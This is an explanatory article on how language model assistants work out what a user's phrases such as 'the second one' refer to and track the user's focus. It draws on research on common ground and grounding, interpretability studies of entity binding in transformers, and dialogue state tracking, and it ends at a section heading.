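# How language model assistants track what the user is referring to and attending to

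## What people do to make sure they mean the same thing

Reference resolution means working out which thing, called the referent, an expression such as "it", "that file" or "the second one" picks out on a given occasion. People do this all day, mostly without noticing, and users of a language model assistant (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers in ordinary language and often works on files and other software) rely on the assistant to do the same. A closely related task is keeping track of the user's focus, which is the thing or task that concerns the user now, rather than everything the conversation has mentioned so far. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers studied both in human conversation long before such assistants existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

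Suppose a programmer asks an assistant which functions in a file called `import.py` handle dates. The assistant replies with a numbered list: `parse_date`, `shift_zone`, `format_date`. The programmer reads it, opens another file, `billing.py`, spends a few minutes there, and then writes "can you fix the second one?" Several things could be the referent:

- `shift_zone`, which stands second in the assistant's list;
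- `format_date`, if it happens to come second in `import.py` itself;
- the second function in `billing.py`, now on the programmer's screen;
- the second of two errors that the editor has underlined in `billing.py`;
- `billing.py` as a whole, the second file of the session.

"Second" requires an ordered set with at least two members, and "one" requires a noun to stand in for. The assistant's list supplies both, and it is the latest numbered set in the conversation, so `shift_zone` is the more likely referent. "Fix" implies that something is broken. If the assistant had said that `shift_zone` mishandles daylight saving, the programmer almost certainly means that function. If all three functions work, the verb is evidence against every item on the list. The minutes in `billing.py` could support either reading. The programmer may have moved on to billing, or may have opened the file because it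 calls `shift_zone` and they wanted to see what had broken. A colleague at the same desk could often tell which by glancing at the screen.

### Common ground

The glance helps because it adds to common ground, which is what the participants in a conversation take to be shared and think the others also take to be shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates both parts of this definition with the example of a woman who will be in town tomorrow. If she emails two friends separately, both know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one email to both, her visit becomes common ground between them.

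In the standard philosophical account, a conversation narrows the possibilities. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, uses "context set" for the states of the world that remain possible given what the participants take for granted. If two people agree that the day will be dry but have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim, their context set contains warm dry days and cool dry days. When one reports a forecast of 24°C and the other accepts it, only the warm dry days remain.

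Stalnaker's notion of a manifest event fits the programmer's case closely. A manifest event is one that the people present mutually recognise as soon as it happens, such as a power cut in a room where two people are sitting together. A remark is normally a manifest event too, but opening a file on one's own machine is one only if the assistant's software reports it and the user knows that it does. A speaker can also presuppose something that was not common ground before. If Alice says she must pick up her sister at the airport, Bob, who had never heard of a sister, will ordinarily accept that she has one. Philosophers call this accommodation. A listener who hears "the second one" may likewise accept that the speaker has some ordered set in mind, but the phrase does not identify the set, and the listener can supply the wrong one without noticing.

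*Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, by Clark and Marshall, shows that two people who tried to confirm common ground by checking what each knows about the other's knowledge would never finish. In their example, Ann wants to ask Bob about "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". Both have read in the early paper that it is *A Day at the Races*, but the late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. If only Ann sees the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film. If Bob also sees the correction and circles it in red, and Ann finds the circle without his knowing, then both know the right film and Ann knows that Bob knows. Bob may still think she means *A Day at the Races*, because he believes she has seen only the early edition. Clark and Marshall also describe a case in which Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows, and the reference can still fail. However many levels Ann checks,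 it is possible to construct a case that fails at the next level, yet people produce phrases like this in seconds.

One possible solution is that people check only three or four levels. Clark and Marshall thought people might do this occasionally but probably not habitually, partly because of evidence from children. In one study, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could handle "he knows that she knows that he knows" in cartoons of people thinking about people thinking. Yet children of six to eight already use definite descriptions properly much of the time.

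Their own answer is copresence. Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. From that one situation, plus the assumptions that Bob is paying attention, is doing so at the same time as Ann, and can reason as she does, Ann could derive every level of the series. So she need not derive any of them. She stores the single fact that they both know about the candle together. Weaker evidence can do the same job if stronger assumptions make up the difference:

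- Physical copresence, as with the candle, supports pointing words such as "that".
- Linguistic copresence arises when someone mentions a thing. It supports "it" and "the candle" afterwards, on the further assumptions that the listener understood the mention and can recall it.
- Membership of the same community supports proper names and other things that everyone in the community knows.
- Indirect copresence combines these: mention a candle, and one can go on to speak of "the wick".

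The programmer's message could rely on either of two kinds of copresence. The list is linguistically copresent because it is in the chat, where both the programmer and the assistant have it. `billing.py` would be physically copresent for two people at one desk, but a user alone with a chat window may only feel as if the assistant can see it too.

### How a remark gets accepted

Copresence accounts for what people can rely on before they speak. They still have to find out, remark by remark, whether the other person has followed. Psychologists call this grounding: the work of establishing that the listener has understood something well enough for present purposes. (Writers on AI often use the same word for tying an answer to source documents, which is a different matter.)

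Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that a speaker cannot add to common ground alone. Each contribution has a presentation and an acceptance. Speaker A presents an utterance for listener B to consider, and B accepts it by giving evidence of having understood it. B's response lets A judge whether B missed the utterance, noticed it without catching the words, caught the words without grasping the meaning, or understood it.

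Clark and Schaefer take their examples from secretly recorded British conversations. In one, A asks what they should do about "this boy". B asks "Duveen?" and A murmurs "m" before B says what he proposes to write. Clark and Schaefer count those two short turns as part of the acceptance of A's question. "Duveen?" is a clarification, a question that settles what the other person meant before the conversation goes on. In another exchange, B asks who "evaluates" a property and A replies that the surveyor does. B objects that he meant who decides the asking price. This is a repair, the correction of a misunderstanding after it has become apparent. It also shows that acceptance is provisional, because A's answer counted as proof of understanding only until B rejected it.

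Clark and Schaefer ranked the evidence B can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column applies their ranking to the programmer's request.

| Evidence | What B does | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps looking and listening | Nothing the user can see in a text chat |
| Relevant next contribution | Answers, or does what A asked | Edits `shift_zone` |
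| Acknowledgement | Nods or says "uh huh" | Writes "Sure, I'll do that" |
| Demonstration | Shows what B took A to mean | Writes "I'll correct the daylight-saving error in `shift_zone`" |
| Display | Repeats A's words | Writes "You'd like me to fix the second one" |

Each acceptance must in turn be accepted by the other person. Clark and Schaefer argue that this doesn't go on forever because each round needs weaker evidence than the one before. For example, one speaker reads out a book number, "F six two", the listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says thanks and moves on.

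The ranking looks doubtful in the last two rows of the table. Repeating "the second one" shows only that the assistant received the words, while naming `shift_zone` shows how it interpreted them, so the user can correct it. Traum argued more generally in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that a demonstration is usually better evidence of understanding than a verbatim display. He also noted that a relevant next turn may reflect either acceptance or obliviousness. A reply passes his test if it would not have made sense without the earlier utterance, as with a short answer to a question. An edit to `shift_zone` also passes, as evidence that the assistant received a request to fix something. Whether the assistant understood the request correctly depends on which function it edited, and the user has to look to find out.

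Clark and Schaefer's phases are hard to build into a system because they are often visible only in hindsight. "Move the boxcar to Corning" is a complete presentation if the listener says "ok", but only half of one if the speaker continues "and load it with oranges". Traum therefore replaced the phases with grounding acts, which advance or check mutual understanding and which a program can label as each utterance arrives. The acts are initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request a repair, request an acknowledgement, and cancel. After every utterance, the program can then determine whether a piece of content counts as grounded. This scheme treats grounding as all or nothing, which Traum himself called an oversimplification. Researchers have since counted acts of this kind in the replies of language models.

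Under the grounding criterion in Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991), both parties must believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so the amount of evidence they need depends on the purpose. Customers who rang British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, and a single wrong digit would have made the call pointless. When it matters who or what is meant, people offer another description ("Joe Wright you mean?"), point, or try out a name with a questioning tone. They also split a sentence into parts and check each one. In one recorded session, an expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump said "Take the spout", described it, and waited for "okay" before explaining where it went. By the same reasoning, an assistant should seek more evidence that it has identified the right item before deleting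 "the second file" than before renaming "the second variable".

People want evidence that they have been understood, but they also want to save work. Clark and Brennan propose a principle of least collaborative effort, on which people minimise the work that both of them do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. Older theories held that speakers should produce complete, clear utterances with as little effort as possible. The newer principle explains why speakers knowingly give imperfect descriptions, like the one who called an abstract figure "the person ice skating that has two arms?" and left the partner to confirm it. A user who asks an assistant "Can you fix the second one?" saves effort in the same way, using six words where a full description would take perhaps fifteen. This is sensible if the assistant can easily fill in the rest, but not if a wrong guess leaves the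 user with an edit to read, reject and undo.

### What a text chat allows

The easiest way to ground a remark depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have. Face-to-face conversation has only the first six in the table below.

| Property | Meaning | Text chat with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both share the same surroundings | No |
| Visibility | Each can see the other | No |
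| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | No, though voice modes have it |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives about when its author produces it | Roughly, once the user presses send |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Hardly; the user can at most interrupt a reply |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes |
| Reviewability | Earlier messages remain to be reread | Yes, as long as the model still receives them |
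| Revisability | The author can revise before sending | Yes for the user |

Of the media that Clark and Brennan classified in 1991, the "terminal teleconference", in which people type to each other over linked screens, is the most similar to a modern chat. They credited it with cotemporality (messages are received as they are produced), sequentiality (turns stay in order) and reviewability (messages can be reread). A modern chat also lets people revise a message privately before sending it, as email does.

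One advantage of chat is that a list of three functions does not fade as speech does, so either party can go back and count. Most of what chat loses is evidence of understanding that takes little effort to give. A speaker face to face sees the listener frown at "the second one" before the sentence is over, and can add "in the list, I mean". In a chat, the user writes the whole request unseen and learns how the assistant took it only from the reply. Sequentiality keeps the turns in order, but the transcript does not show that the programmer opened `billing.py` between two of them.

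Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, described what happens when a computer gives users little evidence of what it has done. A user types a command to copy a report into "public", gets a bare prompt back, and does the same with a budget file. No directory called "public" exists, so the computer has copied the report to a file of that name and then overwritten it with the budget. After this happens, users learn to list the directory after every copy. Brennan argued that people and systems often lack the evidence to coordinate what each of them knows, and that the person tends to do the extra checking. Assistants give far more feedback than a 1990s command line, but a fluent "Done, I've fixed it" still confirms only that something happened, so the user has to check what was changed.

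### How well people do it

People do not always consult common ground, so it would be unfair to measure assistants against a listener who does. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), a participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a sixteen-slot grid. The director, secretly a member of the research team, told the participant which objects to move. Some slots were closed on the director's side, so only the participant could see what was in them. In one arrangement, the participant could see three candles, but the smallest was hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two he could see.

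Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the slot for an average of 420 milliseconds when it held a hidden candle, compared with 178 when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. They also took about a second and a half longer to settle on the right object when the candle was there. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of the test trials, and in most of those cases they moved it. In the second experiment, participants placed the hidden objects themselves, so they almost certainly knew what the director could not see, but they still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials. Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes search from their own point of view and use common ground to correct the result.

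The design somewhat favoured the hidden candle, which matched "small" better than the intended one did. *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation* (Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell, 2003) used a hidden object identical to the shared one. The hidden object still interfered, but listeners were always more likely to look at the object that both parties knew about. *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference* (Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus, 2008) tested how early listeners take the speaker's perspective into account. Its displays could hold two pairs of objects, such as a large and a small duck and a large and a small box. If the speaker could not see the large box, only the ducks formed a pair for the speaker, so "the small..." already pointed to the small duck. Listeners began to favour that duck during the adjective, before they heard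 the noun.

Listeners use common ground early, but private knowledge still gets in the way, and the balance seems to depend on how the two points of view differ. In all the studies above, the speaker saw less than the listener. In *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025), the two views could conflict. The speaker studied a screen, prepared a description and looked away, and one object then changed while only the listener was watching. Listeners resolved a phrase like "the large A" early only if both their own view and the speaker's outdated view allowed it. When the views conflicted, listeners were slower to respond and looked less at the target. Barr and colleagues leave open whether people stop drawing such inferences in that situation or cannot keep two incompatible views in mind at once.

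Both situations also occur in work with an assistant. An assistant that has run a search may hold ten results that the user has never seen. Like the hidden candles, these results cannot be what the user means by "the second one", however well one fits. Conflict arises when the programmer reorders the functions in `import.py` after the assistant has read it.

### What an assistant receives

An assistant's evidence about the user comes from its context, which is all the text, images and tool results the model receives when it produces a reply. The context usually starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the service and is often hidden from the user. The transcript of the conversation follows, or as much of it as the software keeps, along with any files and images the user attached and the output of any tools the assistant ran. Some services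 also insert stored memories, which are short notes from earlier sessions.

Unless some software records and adds this information, the context doesn't show where the user is looking, how long the user paused over the last answer, whether the user read it to the end, what other windows are on the screen, or what the user has done since the previous message. In the programmer's case, the assistant has the list, the word "fix" and whatever it said earlier about daylight saving, so `shift_zone` is a good guess. An editor plug-in that attached the name of the open file to every message would add `billing.py` to the context, which would make a second reading a serious possibility. The file name still wouldn't show whether the programmer had moved on from `shift_zone` or had opened `billing.py` to see what `shift_zone` had broken.

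## How a language model links a mention to the right thing in its context

Even when everything relevant is in the context, the model still has to connect each mention with the right thing. Researchers have mostly studied this in short invented texts such as:

> The coffee went into Box Z, the stone into Box M and the map into Box H. What is in Box M?

The answer is "stone". The labels are arbitrary, so the model can't recall the answer from training. As it processes the text, it has to link each object to its own box, which researchers call binding.

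### Attention inside a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called an activation. The activations pass through dozens of layers, and each layer adds information to them.

Some of that information comes from other tokens, through components called attention heads. A head computes a query vector *q* for the current token, and a key vector *k<sub>j</sub>* and a value vector for each available token *j*. The weight on token *j* is proportional to exp(*q*·*k<sub>j</sub>*/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in *q*, so a closer match between query and key gives a larger weight. The head then adds the weighted values to the current token's activation. To answer the question about Box M, some heads at the end of the text must put more weight on "stone"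 than on "coffee" or "map".

Attention heads can use only the current token and earlier ones. When the model processes "stone", it has not yet reached "Box M", and this affects how it can find the answer.

Attention in this sense is a set of numerical weights that each head recomputes for every token, whereas the user's attention is what they are looking at or concerned with. A head may put a large weight on a function that the user stopped thinking about ten minutes ago. It cannot put any weight on a window that is missing from the context, even if the user is looking at it.

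### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches the same abstract tag, or binding ID, to both members of a pair. Coffee and Box Z would share one tag, stone and Box M a second, and map and Box H a third. To answer what Box M contains, the model would find the tag on Box M and then the object with the same tag.

In their notation, the activation for an entity *e* (here a box) in pair *k* is Γ<sub>E</sub>(*e*, *k*), and the activation for its attribute *a* (here an object) is Γ<sub>A</sub>(*a*, *k*). They proposed that each is a simple sum:

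Γ<sub>E</sub>(*e*, *k*) = *f*<sub>E</sub>(*e*) + *b*<sub>E</sub>(*k*)  and  Γ<sub>A</sub>(*a*, *k*) = *f*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(*k*)

The *f* terms represent what each thing is, and the *b* terms represent which pair it belongs to. If this is correct, it should be possible to move the *b* term from "stone" to "coffee" without changing either word.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the model LLaMA-30B, using texts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. They calculated the average difference between the second country's activation and the first's over 500 samples. Averaging cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags. They did the same for the people and scored the answers against the original text.

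| Tags swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model give each person the other's city, and swapping both sets restored the correct answers. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Tags also carried over between tasks. In a version with three pairs, tags from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% by chance. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound things in a different way.

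They also found that the model confuses tags that lie close together. When they moved one pair's tag near the other's, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs.

### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a language model links an object to its box largely by order of mention. They gave Llama2-7B texts with seven boxes and analyzed its activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In the middle layers, the activations for the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced the boxes.

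They then moved the activation for Box Z, the first box, along this direction. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two it answered "map". Further steps produced later objects, though the model sometimes repeated or skipped one. The order seems to work like a position on a continuous scale, with each item covering a range of values.

This scale mainly records the order in which the objects and boxes appear, rather than their token positions or which object is in which box. When Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, every box moved further into the text, but its place on the scale hardly depended on the length of the filler. When they rewrote the sentences so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with nothing inside the boxes, the objects and boxes still lined up in order on the scale.

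When each thing has several properties, one number is not enough to identify a property. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that gave, for example, each person's birthplace and current home. The activations formed a grid, with the order of people along one axis and the order of relations along the other. Shifting an activation along either axis pushed the model towards the answer from the neighbouring cell.

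Binding IDs may not be unique to transformers. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and found signs of binding IDs even in networks without attention, as long as the training data were varied enough.

### Three ways to find the answer

Order works well for three boxes but poorly for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine it with two other ways of retrieving an item:

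- The positional mechanism works out that Box M belongs to the second clause and retrieves the object from the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the label "Box M" itself and retrieves the object that goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the word "stone".

The reflexive mechanism is useful because of the order of the words. "Stone" comes before "Box M", so its activation cannot contain the box's label, and a search for that label will not find "stone". When the model reaches "Box M", it can look back at "stone" and form a pointer to it, which the model can use later to answer the question. If the text said "Box M contains the stone", the label would come first and the lexical mechanism could work.

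All three normally lead to "stone", so the answer alone cannot show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by copying activations between two texts. Their illustration uses people and foods, but the same design works with a fourth box:

- Text 1: The coffee went into Box Z, the stone into Box M, the map into Box H and the coat into Box L. What is in Box L?
- Text 2: The map went into Box M, the stone into Box Z, the coffee into Box H and the coat into Box L. What is in Box M?

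The experimenter runs the model on text 2 and saves the activation of the final token just before the model retrieves the answer. The experimenter then puts this activation into the run on text 1 and sees what the model answers.

| What the copied activation holds | Answer to text 1 |
|---|---|
| A position: first clause | Coffee |
| A label: Box M | Stone |
| A pointer to "map" | Map |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Coat |

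Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine on two tasks and two of the models on all ten tasks. In a list of twenty items, position largely determined the answer for the first and last items but accounted for only about 20% of answers for items in the middle. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions and came from items near the predicted position. The positional signal had spread over several neighbouring items, while the other two signals still picked out single items.

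They also checked that the reflexive signal was a pointer and not the answer itself. They made the answer to the second text "cod", a word that did not appear in the first. If the activation had already contained the word, the model would have answered "cod", but it did not. It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation one layer later, after retrieval.

To see how the signals combine, they fitted a formula to the probabilities that Gemma-2-2B gave to each of the twenty items:

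score(*i*) = *w*<sub>pos</sub> · *N*(*i*; *i*<sub>P</sub>, σ²) + *w*<sub>lex</sub> · [*i* = *i*<sub>L</sub>] + *w*<sub>ref</sub> · [*i* = *i*<sub>R</sub>]

The first term is a bell curve centred on the item that the positional mechanism predicts, and its width varies along the list. The other terms add a spike at the item predicted by the lexical or reflexive mechanism; each bracket equals 1 for that item and 0 for the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula's probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's. A version that put all the probability on the predicted position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all twenty items as equally likely. When the answer comes first in its clause, as in the sentences about the boxes, removing the reflexive term lowered the similarity to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowered it only to 0.94.

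The experiments show that position becomes blurred in the middle of a list, but they do not fully explain why. Longer lists are part of the cause. Feng and Steinhardt found that models confuse nearby tags, which suggests that the middle of a list is crowded. Distance also matters. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the items, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item, and the lexical mechanism weakened. They suggest that this may help explain the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

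These questions always named a person or thing. A request for "the eleventh one" names neither, so the model may rely more on position, which is least reliable at that point in a list. If so, numbering the list should help, because the model can then match the numeral "11".

Models also vary widely in how many links they can hold. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Among open models of up to 12 billion parameters, the median was 3 pairs for those trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for more recent ones.

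### When the contents change

If the text adds "Swap the contents of Box Z and Box M" before the question, the model could update its record of both boxes immediately, or it could keep the original links and apply the swap only when it reaches the question.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, found evidence for the second option in four Gemma and Llama models. Information about the correct object travelled to the answer directly from its first mention in the text. Information about the boxes took a separate route through the swap instruction and redirected the search. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy on the task, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads.

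If assistants work the same way on files, the old version of a list remains available after an edit, and the assistant has to apply every later change to that version to answer correctly.

### Who knows what

People also choose words according to what their listener knows, so a model interpreting those words may need to keep one person's information separate from another's. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this with stories in which two characters each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If asked what Bob believes is in the cup, the model should answer "unknown".

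They found that the models used a process called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag, such as "second drink". One copy, the address, is stored with the information to retrieve, the payload. The other, the pointer, is stored at a later token, where the information is used. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the later token. In the belief stories, one lookback uses the character and the container to find which drink the question is about, and another retrieves the word for that drink.

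One experiment separated these two steps using two stories. The correct answer was "coffee" for the first story, where it was the second drink, and "tea" for the other, where it was the first drink. The researchers copied the final token's activation from the second story into the run on the first. When they did this after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the first story, because the activation at that stage encoded "first drink" but not yet a specific word.

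If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses a further lookback to link that sentence to the question, which lets it use Carla's action to work out what Bob believes. Because the stories had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what information this step retrieves. Each experiment used only 80 stories, all of which the model already answered correctly, so the results explain how the model reaches correct answers but don't measure its accuracy.

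Language models may use the same mechanism for beliefs as for other kinds of context. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave three small models texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found a small set of directions in the activations that controlled which colour the model reported. Directions fitted to one kind of context, such as beliefs, also worked for others, such as fiction or the past.

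This kind of separation could help an assistant account for what the user has not seen, such as search results that only the assistant received. However, the stories state explicitly who can see what, and users rarely tell an assistant what they haven't seen.

Models do not seem to keep a fixed place for what the user has mentioned. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined conversations in which a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. They found that Qwen3-32B used one representation for the character under discussion and another for the previous one. Which representation it used depended on the order of the descriptions, not on who gave them, although traces of characters the user described lasted slightly longer.

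Bogdan and Lindsey also found that a model can hold information without using it to answer. A simple classifier could read the previous character's trait from the current character's activations, but when they altered those activations, the model's answers about the previous character did not change.

Newer models may work differently. Most models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested had trouble with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which requires two links to the same word, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. These tests required immediate answers, and a model that reasons in writing first could avoid the difficulty by splitting the sentence in two.

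### Which part of an image

When the context includes an image, the model has to link words to regions of it. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for attention heads that follow the region a model is describing. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. For each head, they measured how much attention weight fell on the panel in question, averaged over 500 strips. They called the 100 highest-scoring of the 1,152 heads gaze heads. When the model described a whole strip without further prompting, the attention weights in these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

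To test whether the gaze heads affected the answer, Gandikota and Bau restricted the heads' image attention to one panel and asked the model what was happening in the strip. The model described that panel 83.1% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. Restricting random heads did not steer the answer, and restricting every head produced gibberish. In ordinary photographs, steering the gaze heads towards an object led the model to name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads. The method worked less well or failed in three models whose image-processing component was kept fixed while the rest of the model was trained to use it.

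Gandikota and Bau also switched the target panel while the model was writing. The model kept numbering its descriptions "1, 2, 3" but described whichever panel they had chosen, so a correct-looking label can come with a description of something else.

Despite their name, gaze heads carry no information about where the user is looking. If a user looks at the fifth panel and asks "what's happening here?", the heads may attend to the first one.

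### From recall to reference

The text determines the one correct answer to "What is in Box M?", but the right response to "Can you fix the second one?" depends on what the user meant, which the text may not reveal. In the programmer's case, a model could correctly link `shift_zone` to second place in the list and to the daylight-saving error, and still edit the wrong function if the programmer meant the second error in `billing.py`.

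The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a model mixes up items that are in its context, clearer labels or a shorter context may help. If it chooses the wrong list, it needs to find evidence of what the user is concerned with or ask, because better recall will only make it retrieve the wrong item more consistently.

The invented texts also leave out much of what makes real requests difficult. Dai and colleagues noted in 2024 that their data were synthetic and called for tests on real text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler that they designed to contain nothing else for the model to track. A real working session may contain several lists, two files with similar names and an item that the user has already rejected, and the user may return to any of them many turns later.

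## Following the user's focus as a conversation moves on

The programmer might leave the date functions to ask about something else, then return many messages later with "can you fix the second one?" The assistant needs to know what the user is focusing on now and which of the user's earlier decisions still apply. Researchers have represented this information as a stack of topics or as a form with named fields, but today's language models usually have only the transcript.

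### A stack of topics

*Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) divides a conversation into segments, each with its own purpose. One purpose can contribute to another. For example, finding the broken function contributes to repairing the date import. Each segment has a focus space, which holds the segment's purpose and the things prominent in that segment.

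The focus spaces form a stack, with the current one on top. If a new segment contributes to the purpose of the segment just before it, its space goes on top. If it contributes to the purpose of a segment further down, the spaces above that segment's space come off first. A listener prefers referents nearer the top. For example, if the top space and the one below each hold a red ball, "the red ball" means the one in the top space. If the only green truck is in the lower space, "the green truck" can still refer to it.

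Lower spaces are usually accessible in this way, but Grosz and Sidner allowed for barriers that hide them. An unrelated interruption is a natural place for a barrier, as in this version of the programmer's case:

| What happens | Focus spaces, top first | Meaning of "the second one" |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer asks which functions handle dates, and the assistant lists three | Date import | `shift_zone` |
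| The programmer says "by the way" and asks which invoices have wrong totals, and the assistant lists four | Invoices, barrier, date import | The second invoice |
| The programmer says "OK, back to the import" | Date import | `shift_zone` |

"By the way" and "back to the import" are cue phrases, which signal to the listener that the structure of the conversation is changing. If the programmer returned to the import without a cue phrase, "the second one" would refer to an invoice.

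On a strict stack, the date import is as easy to reach after a hundred messages about invoices as after two. Some linguists have therefore proposed a small cache of recently used items instead. A long interruption would push the date functions out of the cache, and the programmer would have to mention them again.

Both proposals are easier to describe than to program. A stack changes with the purposes of the conversation, and Grosz and Sidner argued that no finite list of possible purposes exists. A program would have to work out how each new message relates to what came before. If the programmer asks "which invoices use `shift_zone`?", the question may be part of the repair or the start of a new job.

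### Ranking the candidates for "it"

A focus space may hold several things that "it" could mean. Grosz, Weinstein and Joshi, in *Centering* (1995), proposed a way to rank them. Each utterance *U<sub>n</sub>* has a set of forward-looking centers, *C<sub>f</sub>*(*U<sub>n</sub>*), which are the things that the next utterance might pick up. They are ranked by prominence, and in English the subject of a sentence usually ranks above the object. The next utterance has one backward-looking center, which links it to the previous one:

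*C<sub>b</sub>*(*U<sub>n+1</sub>*) = the highest-ranked member of *C<sub>f</sub>*(*U<sub>n</sub>*) that *U<sub>n+1</sub>* mentions or implies

In one example, Terry wants Tony to come sailing and calls him at 6 AM. The next sentence is "He was sick and furious at being woken up so early." Readers tend to take "he" to be Terry, who has been the focus of the story, until they reach "sick" and have to reinterpret it. Writing "Tony was sick" avoids the problem.

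The same thing can happen with code. If the assistant writes "`shift_zone` calls `parse_date`" and the user asks "does it handle leap years?", the ranking favours `shift_zone` as the referent of "it". But leap years are more likely to matter in `parse_date`, so the assistant has to consider both the ranking and what the question is about.

### Slots and values

Systems that book hotels and trains support only a few tasks, so their designers can list in advance what a user can ask for, as slots such as hotel area, price range and number of nights. The program updates the value of each slot after every message, a process called dialogue state tracking. If a user asks for a cheap hotel in the north and then says "actually, make it the centre", the tracker should replace "north" with "centre" and keep "cheap". If the user says "the same area as the restaurant", the tracker must also find out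 which area that is.

The best-known test collection is MultiWOZ, released in 2018. It contains about 10,000 written conversations in which one person played a customer and another played the booking system. The usual score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns where every slot has the correct value.

This is a strict measure. If a system has ten slots, gets each one right 97% of the time and makes its errors independently, it gets everything right on 0.97<sup>10</sup> of turns, or about 74%. With thirty slots, this falls to 40%. But errors are rarely independent, so with ten slots the score could be as high as 97% if all the errors fell on the same turns, or as low as 70% if no two did. An error also makes later turns wrong until it is corrected. If the tracker records the wrong area at the third of ten turns and never corrects it, eight turns count as wrong.

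In 2019, a neural tracker called TRADE got just under 49% of turns in the MultiWOZ dataset entirely right. A corrected edition of the dataset released that year changed about a third of the labels, so some of TRADE's apparent errors were probably mistakes in the data.

The strictness is reasonable for bookings, since a cheap hotel in the wrong city doesn't meet the user's request. The larger limitation is that designers must foresee every slot. They can provide one for the number of nights, but they can't list every function, error or file a programmer may ask about, partly because the programmer may create new ones during the conversation.

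### Rereading the transcript

For each reply, a general assistant's model infers from the transcript what applies now, so it does not need a stack or a form to track the user's focus. Some assistants also write summaries or to-do lists as an explicit record, but the model processes these as more text in its context.

| | Focus stack | Slots and values | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Prominent things and purposes in the open segments | The current value of each slot | All the messages that the software keeps |
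| After an interruption | The interruption comes off the stack | Values for both tasks remain | Both topics remain |
| After a correction | The theory has no specific rule | The new value replaces the old one | Both values remain |
| Main difficulty | Recognising the user's purpose | Foreseeing what users will want | Telling what is current from what is out of date |

The transcript works for any subject, and it lets the model return to a topic that a stack would have discarded. But it also keeps prices the user has changed, proposals the user has rejected, and the assistant's mistakes. The model has to identify these each time it replies.

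### Letting go of an old topic

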